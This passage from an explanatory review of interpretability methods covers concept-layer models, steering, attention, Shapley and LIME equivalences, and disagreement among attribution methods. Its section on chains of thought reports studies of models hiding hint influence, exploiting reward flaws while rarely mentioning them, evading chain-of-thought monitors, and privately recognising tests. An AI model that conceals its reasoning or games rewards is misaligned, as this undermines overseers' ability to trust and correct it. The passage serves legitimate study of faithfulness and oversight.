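The concept layer contains about 4% of the model's parameters. It grows more slowly than the transformer, so its share falls as models get larger. The share was about 89% in a model with 10 million parameters and would be below 1% in the largest models.

The loss in performance is harder to measure. The table shows average benchmark scores, in percent, for Steerling-8B and models of similar size. The first column covers seven benchmarks. The second covers six, measured after developers had trained the models to follow instructions.

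| Model | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues call the model competitive because the others used between 2 and 16 times as much computation in training. That is fair for the base model but generous for the instruction-trained one, which scores about 12 points below the average of the other five. Neither column isolates the concept layer's effect on the scores, since the models also differ in training data and methods. Isolating it would require a second 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the same data without the layer.

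Madsen and colleagues did make that comparison with smaller models, over a thousandfold range of computation. The models with a concept layer improved slightly faster as computation increased, so the penalty didn't grow. But they acknowledge that part of the faster improvement is an artefact, because the smallest models had most of their parameters in the concept layer and started out unusually weak.

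### What the labels mean

The exact equation shows how much a concept's vector contributed to a score, but not whether the concept's label describes the vector. Madsen and colleagues distinguish these two properties and give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The equation would correctly predict the effect of editing this concept, but the label would be incomplete.

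Several automated steps produced the labels. A language model tagged 44 million passages, software grouped the tags into clusters, and the language model named each cluster. A smaller model then assigned the resulting concepts to the training data. A language model rated the relevance of these assignments from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the concept was at least minimally present, and the average rating was 2.94.

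The labels also apply to whole passages, not to tokens. If the model gives a concept a probability k_t at each token t, training compares the passage's label with

1 − Π(1 − k_t)

which is the probability that the concept appears at least once. With values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 this is 0.8. The same values in a different order also give 0.8, so the label doesn't teach the model which token expresses the concept.

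To check the labels, Madsen and colleagues showed people lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept. People found a recognizable concept in 55% of cases and judged 17% of the lists incoherent. In a blind comparison of 34 concepts, the automatic labels scored 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fit the words, compared with 3.50 for labels written by other people. This is good evidence that the labels describe the passages, but the evaluation didn't involve Steerling-8B, so it doesn't show that the model's vectors match the labels.

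Another measurement does involve the model. For each concept, a language model rates how well the label matches the tokens whose scores the concept's vector raises most. The average was 3.77 out of 5, which is encouraging because no loss directly trained for this match. But the rating measures only a concept's effect on the output. A concept could promote words about sports and still be active mostly when the text is about men.

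To guard against leakage, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones for much of the training, so that the output layer couldn't come to rely on extra information in the predictions. In a small-scale test, phasing out this replacement entirely reduced the match between vectors and labels from about 3.7 to 2.6. They also penalized correlation between the named and unnamed parts. That measure of overlap still rose from 1.5 to 2.9 when the model learned to follow instructions, and it detects only linear relationships.

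### Steering and the layers below

If the labels are accurate, raising a concept's activation should produce text about that concept. Madsen and colleagues tested this by adding a concept's vector to the transformer's internal activations. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read. Before training on steering, the scores were 1.07 and 0.97. Describing the concept in the prompt instead scored 0.91 and 1.59, so steering expressed the concept more strongly but produced much worse prose. About a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strong the steering was. Later training, which included practice with steering, raised the scores to 1.25 and 1.06.

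No one could have predicted these results from the equation for the scores, which covers only the last, linear step. Steering adds the vector to earlier layers, which can transform it in complicated ways. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single vector that steers ordinary language models towards four different tasks, depending on its strength. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. He didn't test Steerling-8B, whose training ties each vector to a label, but its lower layers are also nonlinear.

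Those layers also determine which concepts the model activates. If "contract law" raised a word's score, the equation gives the size of the increase but not the reason the concept was active. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

The model also provides two explanations that aren't composition in the same sense. It scores the prompt's tokens with integrated gradients, a dependence method, using the mask token as the baseline. This baseline is better than most because masked positions appear throughout the model's training. The model finds related training data by converting its activations into the format of a separate embedding model and searching for similar passages. Madsen and colleagues describe the results as similar data, not as data that caused the output.

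### Written explanations and chains of thought

Language models can also generate text that explains their own answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes natural language explanations, which give a reason in free text, from chains of thought, which set out steps before the answer. Sun also separates faithfulness from plausibility, since an explanation can be clear and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer.

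Whether the answer depends on the text is partly a matter of which comes first. A model that writes its reason after the answer can't have used the written reason to reach it. With a chain of thought, the model takes the steps it has written as input when it produces the answer. Madsen and colleagues write that training doesn't tie the text to the computation. This is true of a reason written afterwards but too strong for a chain of thought, since a model multiplying two long numbers may need to write down the intermediate results to reach the answer.

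A model can ignore its chain of thought when it answers. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains short or inserted mistakes into them, and checked whether the answers changed. The answers changed often on some tasks and hardly at all on others. So the same model can compute its answer from the explanation on one task and write an explanation without using it on another.

A chain of thought can also leave out something that affected the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 by adding a bias to the prompt. In one version, the correct option in all the example questions was (A). In another, the user suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations that supported biased answers, only one mentioned the bias.

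Models trained to reason at length mention what influenced their answers more often, but still not reliably. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rate of mentioning hints at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one benchmark and 20% on a harder one.

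In another experiment, models trained in environments where a flaw let them earn rewards for wrong answers learned to exploit it in over 99% of cases. In most of the environments, they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful chains without planting hints. They asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. By their measure, this happened in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These rates are much lower than those for hints, partly because the tests measure different things. A chain that omits a hint is incomplete, while contradictory arguments suggest that the model chose its answer before arguing for it.

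A common reply is that chains of thought are most informative when the task is too hard to do without them. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that on such tasks, models struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor that read the chain. This supports using chains to detect complicated misbehaviour, but it is little help to an applicant refused by a bank, because a model doesn't need to write anything down to use her neighbourhood in its decision.

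*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe the model's activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions showed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its text. The training rewards good reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked the cases with other methods.

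All of these tests depend on how researchers define faithfulness. It isn't yet clear which faithfulness measures are reliable, so Sun's thesis includes a framework for testing them.

### Attention weights

Attention weights are the hardest case for the definition of composition. An attention layer outputs a weighted average of the vectors h_i from different positions, c = Σ α_i·h_i. Li and colleagues write that the weights α_i are usually interpretable, because each one represents the strength of a path through which information flows. The model computes the weights itself and uses them to produce its output, so they seem to fit the definition, but the survey classifies them under dependence.

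That label does fit some of the methods in the same row of the table. Attention rollout, for example, combines the weights of all the layers into one score per token. It averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, to allow for information that skips the layer, and multiplies the results. The model never performs this calculation, so rollout is an operation added after training, whereas reading the weights of one layer adds nothing to the model.

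An attention weight can be part of the computation without measuring importance. Suppose two words have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and their vectors would add 0.1 and 2 to the output if each had a weight of 1. They contribute 0.07 and 0.6, so the word with the larger weight supplies about a tenth of the total. If each vector would add 1 at a weight of 1, the output would be 1 for any weights that sum to 1.

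In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention is not explanation. In recurrent networks that classified text and answered questions, they found that attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could lead to almost the same predictions. The second result is less surprising in a recurrent network, because each word's vector also contains information about the words around it, so many of the vectors can be nearly interchangeable. The same year, Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith reported that removing the item with the highest attention weight often left the decision unchanged.

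Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights independently for each input, which a trained model cannot do. When they trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention weights, they found this harder, though the difficulty varied by dataset. On some datasets, models did just as well with equal weights for every word, so there was nothing for attention to explain. On others, they gave the weights to a simpler network that couldn't see the context of each word. This network performed better with the original weights than with the alternative ones, which suggests that the original weights contained information about which words mattered. They also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

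Danish Pruthi and colleagues showed in 2020 that developers can exploit this freedom. They penalized models for giving attention to certain words, such as gendered pronouns in a task where gender was useful. The models learned to give these words very little attention but still used them for their predictions.

More recent evidence on transformers is limited. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) applied rollout to a small model that classified film reviews. Rollout often highlighted punctuation and a special token at the start of the text instead of words like "wonderful". But this assessment was qualitative and relied partly on what people would expect to matter. A transformer may well store information about the whole sentence at the special token, so a high score there could be accurate, though not much use to a reader.

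## When different categories give the same explanation

Proxy methods and dependence methods often give the same explanation of the function f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2, which should be rare if the four relations separated kinds of explanation. The table shows the scores at (1, 1) with the baseline at (0, 0), along with scores for a second function. C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds normally distributed noise to the inputs instead of switching features off.

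| Method | Relation | Scores for 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2 | Scores for x1·x2² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Dependence | (4, 1) | (1/3, 2/3) |
| Shapley values, by enumeration | Dependence | (4, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| KernelSHAP | Proxy | (4, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| LIME, equally weighted | Proxy | (4, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Gradient | Dependence | (5, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Occlusion | Dependence | (5, 2) | (1, 1) |
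| SmoothGrad | Dependence | (5, 2) | (1 + σ², 2) |
| C-LIME | Proxy | (5, 2) | (1 + σ², 2) |

For f, eight methods give only two different explanations, and each comes from both proxy and dependence methods. This agreement is partly luck, because f is a straight line in either input when the other is fixed, which hides many differences between methods. The second function curves in x2, and the eight methods give five different explanations for it.

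Equally weighted LIME still matches the Shapley values on the second function, but only because that function has two inputs. For x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), each input has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a LIME score of 1/4. Switching on an input changes the output only when the other two are already on. This happens in a quarter of the on/off patterns, which LIME weights equally, and in a third of the orders in which the inputs could be switched on, which Shapley values average over.

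The two remaining agreements are each between a proxy method and a dependence method. KernelSHAP always matches enumeration if it uses every pattern, and C-LIME matches SmoothGrad for any model without jumps.

### C-LIME and SmoothGrad

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) introduced C-LIME and proved that its expected explanation equals SmoothGrad's when both draw inputs from the same normal distribution. C-LIME draws random inputs around the case being explained, runs the model on them and fits a linear model to the outputs by least squares. SmoothGrad averages the model's slopes at inputs drawn the same way.

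With one input, the slope of a least-squares line is cov(a, f(a))/σ². A result called Stein's lemma states that, for normal noise, cov(a, f(a)) is σ² times the average slope of f. The two factors of σ² cancel, which leaves the average slope. With several inputs and a covariance matrix Σ, both methods converge to

Σ⁻¹·cov(a, f(a))

For f at (1, 1), the covariance of a1 with 3·a1 + 2·a1·a2 is 3σ² + 2σ² = 5σ², so the score is 5.

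The equality holds for averages over infinitely many samples. In Agarwal and colleagues' bounds, the number of samples SmoothGrad needs to converge grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while the number C-LIME needs grows slightly faster than the number of features. SmoothGrad also converged faster in their experiments.

Stein's lemma also fails for models with jumps. For example, a decision tree might refuse every applicant with an income below 30,000. For an applicant who earns exactly 30,000, SmoothGrad, a dependence method, returns 0 because the slope is zero at every sampled income. Only C-LIME, a proxy method, gives a sensible answer, which with noise of 1,000 is that approval rises by about 0.4 per thousand of income.

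### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extended this kind of result to eight methods. Their definition of local function approximation is the general recipe for a proxy, which picks the closest model g from a readable class G, applied to a neighbourhood of the case x0:

g* = argmin over g in G of E[ℓ(f, g, x0, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z

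The random ξ alters x0 by addition or multiplication, and its distribution Z defines the neighbourhood. Han and colleagues require the average of the loss ℓ to be zero exactly when f and g agree throughout the neighbourhood. In all eight methods, g is linear and its weights are the explanation.

| Method | How the inputs vary | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Added normal noise | Outputs |
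| SmoothGrad | Added normal noise | Slopes |
| Gradient | Added normal noise that shrinks to nothing | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | All inputs multiplied by one random number between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | The same, with the number close to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Features switched off, with more weight on copies close to the original | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
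| Occlusion | One feature switched off at a time | Drops in output |

Gradient methods enter the framework through a gradient-matching loss:

ℓ = ‖∇f(x0 ⊕ ξ) − ∇g(x0 ⊕ ξ)‖²

Here ⊕ stands for addition or multiplication, and ∇ for the slopes with respect to ξ. Since a linear g has the same slopes everywhere, the average squared distance is smallest when its slopes equal the averages of the explained model's slopes. With added normal noise, these averages are SmoothGrad. With multiplication, the chain rule adds a factor of x0, which gives integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. The same random number has to multiply every input. With a separate number for each, x1·x2² would get scores of 1/3 and 1/2, which don't add up to the output of 1.

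Occlusion fits the definition less well, because g has to match a quantity computed from f rather than f itself. The inputs with a single feature switched on are (1, 0) and (0, 1), where f is 3 and 0, so matching f's outputs there would give scores of (3, 0). To get occlusion's (5, 2), Han and colleagues have g match the drop in f's output when that feature is switched off.

They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any model in G can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least d.

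Every linear function differs from f by at least 0.5 somewhere on the unit square. Equally weighted LIME's fit, 4·x1 + x2 − 0.5, is off by exactly 0.5 at all four corners. The gradient's fit, 5·x1 + 2·x2 − 2, is exact at (1, 1) but off by 2 at (0, 0). Which fit is better depends on whether we care about tiny changes to (1, 1) or the whole range down to the baseline.

The theorem is less deep than its name suggests. The proof finds the input where the explanation does worst and chooses a neighbourhood that includes it, so the result amounts to saying that a straight line can't match a curve everywhere. The experiments are more useful, because they show that which method does best depends largely on the test. Han and colleagues explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy, then altered the features each method had ranked as least important. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated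 gradients and gradient × input did best when the features were set to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when noise was added.

Some methods don't fit the framework, including guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and LRP. DeepLIFT and LRP both pass scores backwards through a network by special rules. They can give different results for two networks that compute the same function, as AttnLRP did for the two ways of writing f, and no approximation of f could do that.

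Han and colleagues exclude Grad-CAM because, they say, its explanations don't depend on the model. This seems to conflict with the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, in which Grad-CAM's maps changed with the weights. A better reason might be that Grad-CAM scores cells inside the network, so it doesn't approximate a function of the inputs.

### Shapley values through all four relations

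The framework shows that different methods have similar aims. Shapley values are a stronger example of overlap, because methods that attach to the model in different ways compute the same number.

A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which features could be added. If x1 comes first, it adds 3 to the output of f, and x2 then adds 2. If x2 comes first, it adds nothing, and x1 then adds 5. The Shapley values are therefore 4 for x1 and 1 for x2. Computing them this way only requires running the model on altered inputs, so it is a dependence method.

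KernelSHAP gets the same numbers from a regression. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) as LIME with a particular choice of weights. With M features, a pattern that has k of them switched on gets the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, k)·k·(M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of patterns of that size. The weight is infinite when all the features are off or all are on, so the linear model has to be exact in both cases. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) writes this as a constraint that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs. For f, the scores must add up to 5 while coming as close as possible to the outputs with one feature on, which are 3 and 0. Those fall short of 5 by 2, and least squares divides the shortfall equally, giving 4 and 1.

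As *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) points out, the regression is exact if it uses every pattern. It is approximate if it samples them. The weights matter a great deal because, according to *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), LIME's usual weights divide nonlinear effects quite differently.

For a linear model, when an analyst replaces removed features with values drawn at random from the data, the Shapley value of feature i is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

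Gradients can also give Shapley values if the analyst first replaces the model with its multilinear extension. This function agrees with the model whenever each feature is fully on or off, and changes linearly with each feature in between. Averaging its slopes from all-off to all-on gives the Shapley values exactly. With a baseline of zero, f is its own multilinear extension, which is why integrated gradients gave its Shapley values. The extension of x1·x2² is x1·x2, so integrated gradients and Shapley values differ for that function.

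Composition also has an example in the ShapNet, a neural network whose layers compute Shapley values as part of making a prediction. These values are exact in the shallow version and approximate in the deep one.

Li and colleagues split this family in their survey. They mention SHAP alongside LIME, whose row in their table is labelled "proxy", but GradSHAP alongside the gradient methods, whose row is labelled "dependence".

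*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) divides the methods more naturally. It sorts 24 algorithms by how they remove features and by how they make the calculation feasible. Only the first choice changes what the scores mean. An analyst can fill in removed features from a fixed baseline, at random from the data (marginal), or from cases that resemble the one at hand (conditional), and can use regression with any of the three. Conditional Shapley values can be nonzero for a feature that the model ignores, such as body mass index in one of the paper's examples, while marginal values are zero. Both could come from KernelSHAP, so two explanations with the same relation to the model can differ on whether a feature matters at all.

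### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP makes Shapley values practical to compute for decision trees by working through the branches instead of every subset of features. The interventional version computes marginal Shapley values exactly for a given background dataset. The path-dependent version is meant to estimate conditional ones. When a feature is absent, this version follows both branches of any split on that feature and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way.

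This shortcut makes the explanation depend on the shape of the tree. For example, a bank might approve only applicants with both a steady income and no missed payments. Of ten past applicants, four had both, four had neither, one had only the steady income and one had only the clean record. Swapping the two features changes neither the rule nor the data, so both should get the same score for an approved applicant. The marginal and conditional Shapley values are both 0.3 for each feature.

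But a tree has to check one feature first. If it checks income first, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives income 0.45 and the clean record 0.15. If it checks the record first, the scores swap. The error arises because, on the income-first tree, TreeSHAP uses a 50% chance of a steady income for an applicant with a clean record. That is the share among all applicants, but the share among those with clean records is 80%. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces the problem to the hidden assumption that the features are independent.

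*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves that two trees that compute the same function can show such reversals throughout a region of inputs. In an example from *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), one such tree gives a feature a positive score and the other gives it a negative one. A bank that explained refusals with these scores could reverse its reasons by rebuilding the tree, without changing any decision.

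### The effect of one training example

Several methods can also measure the influence of a training example, but here their answers differ more. For example, they can give different values for how much the 10 contributes to the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, which we use again here.

Retraining without the 10 lowers the mean by 2, while influence functions, a closed-form method, put the effect at 1.5.

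Datamodels are a proxy method. Researchers train the model on many random subsets of the data, then fit a linear model that predicts the output based on which examples each subset contained. If the subsets here are the six possible pairs, the mean averages 6 across pairs that include the 10 and 2 across pairs that don't, a difference of 4. A linear model reproduces all six results exactly because the mean of a pair is half its sum.

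So the effect is 2, 1.5 or 4, depending on whether it is the effect of removing the 10 from the full set, reducing its weight slightly, or including it in a training set half the size. With thousands of examples, the first two would be nearly equal, but the datamodel would still describe smaller training sets unless the researchers made the subsets almost complete.

Datamodels take a lot of compute because each subset needs its own training run. TRAK, a later method, estimates them in a transformed space where the learning problem is convex. Zhang and colleagues argue from parallels like these that methods for features, training data and internal components all use the same three techniques: perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. For instance, attribution patching is a variant of activation patching that uses gradients and takes less compute. Perturbation and gradients roughly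 fall under the dependence relation, and linear approximation under the proxy relation. Zhang and colleagues also note that LIME belongs under both perturbation and linear approximation, and this overlap blurs the distinction between dependence and proxy.

### A formula for LIME

LIME is the standard example of a proxy, yet in some cases its explanation has a closed form. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied the version for tables of data. This version divides each feature into bins, usually quartiles, and records only whether a sampled value falls into the same bin as the case being explained. For a linear model with weights a_j, they prove that with enough samples the score of feature j approaches

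−a_j·θ_j / [α_j·(1 − α_j)]

Here α_j is the weighted share of samples in the bin, and θ_j depends on the bin's edges. The expression equals a_j times the difference between the feature's average value inside the bin and its average outside it.

The score is therefore zero whenever the two averages are equal, however large a_j is. Suppose incomes are standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the quartiles meet at −0.67, 0 and 0.67, and an applicant is at 0.6. LIME gives more weight to samples near the applicant, and a setting called the bandwidth determines how near. At a bandwidth of about 0.88, the averages are equal and income disappears from the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg warn that this can happen. Their formula also implies that the score turns negative at smaller bandwidths, even though the model's output rises with income. Most of the nearby samples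 outside the applicant's bin are then just above 0.67, so the average outside is higher than the average inside.

This analysis used a slightly simplified LIME. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) covers the default software and any model, not only linear ones. The limit is again explicit, but it contains averages of the model's output, which usually have to be estimated by running the model. Features that the model ignores get a score of zero, apart from sampling noise. The explanation stays the same as long as the case stays in its bins, but can change completely when the case crosses a bin edge. For models that are constant within regions, such as decision trees, LIME can produce misleading artefacts.

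For a linear target model, LIME meets the survey's definition of closed-form because its scores follow from a formula in the model's weights. LIME's relation to a model therefore seems to depend on which model it explains.

LIME also undermines an attempt to define dependence more narrowly, as covering only scores that are simple combinations of the model's outputs or slopes. Fitted coefficients might seem to fall outside this. But once the samples and features are fixed, a least-squares coefficient is always a weighted sum of outputs. Equally weighted LIME's score for x1 is just

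[f(1, 0) + f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) − f(0, 1)] / 2 = (3 + 5 − 0 − 0) / 2 = 4

Anyone could compute this weighted sum without fitting a model, and would call that a dependence method. Only LIME's selection of a few features requires more than a weighted sum.

### Sorting by axioms

Grouping methods by their mathematical properties gives different groups from grouping them by relation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2024) considers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, but the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME don't.

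The theorem concerns questions such as whether raising an applicant's income slightly would raise the output. It holds when the model class includes piecewise linear functions, as neural networks do, and the baseline lies partly outside the range of changes in question. Under these conditions, someone who sees only a complete and linear score can't be sure of doing better than random guessing. In the worst case, their chances of correctly recognising a rising model and a falling one add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

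Two models with one input show why. The functions x and 3·x − 2·x² both go from 0 at the baseline, x = 0, to 1 at x = 1, so a complete method must give both a score of 1. But at x = 1 the first has a slope of 1 and the second has a slope of −1. The proof builds such pairs for any two kinds of local behaviour by adjusting the model far from the case until the scores match.

The worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the sign and size of a score showed which way to change a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to random. To answer such questions, they recommend running the model many times on the changes of interest.

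They also state that the gradient always succeeds for sufficiently small changes, but how small the changes must be depends on how sharply the model curves, which the gradient doesn't show. Günther and colleagues extend their negative result about gradients to SHAP on decision trees when the trees can be any depth, but SHAP is informative when the trees are shallow. In their results, what we already know about the model matters more than how the method attaches to it.

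Complete methods still have value despite the theorem. When f rises from 0 to 5, a score of 4 for x1 is its correct share of that rise under a particular sharing rule. But the score is a poor guide to what happens if x1 goes from 1 to 1.1.

### How often methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports that 21 of 25 data scientists said explanation methods often disagreed about the same prediction. They cared about the top features, their order and the signs of their scores, but hardly at all about the exact values.

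The researchers then compared six methods on several models and four datasets. On data about criminal defendants, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. All four are dependence methods that use gradients, so a reader couldn't have predicted the split from their relation to the model or the type of model they accept.

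On a linear model, methods from different categories fall into two groups, and the methods within each group give the same explanation. Suppose the output is 3·x1 + x2 and the input is (0.1, 5). The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME all return the slopes, (3, 1), and rank x1 first. Gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP return the contributions relative to a baseline of zero, (0.3, 5), and rank x2 first. Both groups describe the model exactly, though people could easily mistake the different rankings for a disagreement about it.

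Other results fit the relations somewhat better. On news articles, gradient methods agreed with one another more than with LIME or KernelSHAP. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, but 0.001 between SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. However, the two proxy methods scored a small number of image regions, while the gradient methods scored individual pixels, which are much harder to rank consistently.

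Practitioners had no good way to choose. In 86% of the responses to a second study, they described an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more about it. This may reduce confusion, but agreement isn't evidence of faithfulness, since two methods can miss the same thing. For example, SHAP and integrated gradients would agree completely about the falling function 3·x − 2·x².

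Some disagreement would remain even with a perfect method. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. A complete ranking places one feature above the other in every pair. Suppose age and work history are strongly correlated and a bank retrains its model. The new version may rely on age where the old one relied on work history, with equal accuracy. A faithful ranking would then have to change, so it would not be stable. The only way to avoid this is to rank the two features as tied, which gives up completeness. This holds for rankings from any of the four categories.

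### Is relation a property of the explanation?

There is a good case that relation describes only how someone computes an explanation. An applicant who learns that income scored 4 and savings scored 1 needs to know what the bank compared her with and how it divided the joint effects. She gains nothing from knowing whether the bank computed the scores by enumeration, regression or a formula. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) defines a large class of methods by just the two choices she needs to know about, a rule for removing features and a rule for summarising the results. Relation doesn't appear in the definition, and adding it wouldn't change any score.

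The case is weaker for methods such as path-dependent TreeSHAP, LRP and DeepLIFT, whose results depend on how the model calculates its output as well as on the function it computes. A full description of their explanations must therefore include that calculation. Even then, the label "dependence" is too broad to help much, because it also covers the gradient, which depends only on the function.

A method's relation to the model also affects what the bank gets besides the scores. C-LIME and SmoothGrad converge to the same scores, but C-LIME also produces a model whose errors the bank can measure. If those errors are large, the bank knows that the slopes leave a lot out. With SmoothGrad, the bank doesn't find this out unless someone computes the errors separately.

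The scores also have different kinds of error. Chen and colleagues note that sampling methods such as KernelSHAP give slightly different answers each time, which an analyst can detect by running them again and reduce by taking more samples. DeepSHAP, which relies on the structure of a neural network, gives the same answer every time, but that answer can be wrong, and repeating the calculation wouldn't reveal the error.

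Composition is the clearest case in which relation means more than the route. A ShapNet and KernelSHAP could assign identical scores to the same prediction. The ShapNet uses its scores to make the prediction, so changing a score inside the network changes the prediction, whereas changing KernelSHAP's scores changes only the explanation. This difference comes from the model, so comparing the scores would not reveal it.

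## How consistently methods can be sorted

Li and colleagues call the dimensions of their scheme orthogonal. This could mean that model type and relation are independent, so that knowing one wouldn't help predict the other, or only that every combination is possible. Their table allows a rough test of both readings, because it gives a model type and a relation for each of 19 groups of methods.

Dependence is the only relation in ten rows, proxy in five and composition in two. Closed-form appears in two rows, both times with dependence. The table below sorts the rows by relation and model type. Five rows occupy two cells each, so the entries add up to 24. The CAM row, for example, occupies two cells because it includes CAM, a closed-form method for one architecture, and Grad-CAM, a dependence method for differentiable networks.

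| Model type | Closed-form | Dependence | Proxy | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-agnostic | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Differentiable | 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Specific architecture | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Nine of the 12 combinations occur. The missing ones are model-agnostic closed-form, model-agnostic composition and differentiable composition.

These counts are weak evidence. Composition has only two entries, which can't fill three cells, so that column was certain to have at least one gap. The same is true of closed-form. The counts also depend on how Li and colleagues divided the methods into rows. Counterfactual and adversarial examples get a row each, though researchers find them with similar algorithms, while CAM and six variants share one. But counting publications instead of rows makes little difference. Of the 72 publications they list, 41 belong to rows with dependence alone (57%, against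 53% of the rows) and 14 to proxy rows (19%, against 26%).

### Why some combinations are missing

The definitions explain the gaps better than the counts do. Inputs and outputs are enough for a dependence method to operate on a model or for a proxy to imitate it, though access to gradients or weights allows more. Both relations therefore occur with every model type.

A closed-form method needs the model's equations, which someone with black-box access doesn't have. Suppose an analyst sets each of the two inputs of f to 0 or 1 and gets the outputs 0, 3, 0 and 5. Both 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2 and 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2² fit these outputs. More queries would rule out the second function but always leave other functions that fit. By definition, then, a closed-form method can't be model-agnostic.

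Li and colleagues suggest that the blanks, such as model-agnostic composition, may indicate unexplored directions. But they define a model-agnostic algorithm as one that doesn't look inside the model, and a composition algorithm as a component of the model, so no future method could be both. Other researchers take this incompatibility for granted. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write that transparent and self-explaining models are always model-specific. Speith notes that the choice between model-agnostic and model-specific applies only to post-hoc methods.

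The combination becomes possible if "model-agnostic" means that a method works with any kind of model. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes an IBM toolkit that includes TED, which trains a model on both decisions and the explanations people gave for them. One version merges each decision with its explanation into a single label. A bank might use three labels: "approve", "refuse because of unstable income" and "refuse because of high debt". Any classifier can learn these, from a random forest to a neural network, and the trained model then outputs explanations along with its decisions.

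But TED can't explain a model the bank already has. It also doesn't make the decision depend on the stated reason, because the model only learns which label goes with which applicant. It fills the gap under a different definition and lacks the guarantee of faithfulness that makes some composition methods attractive.

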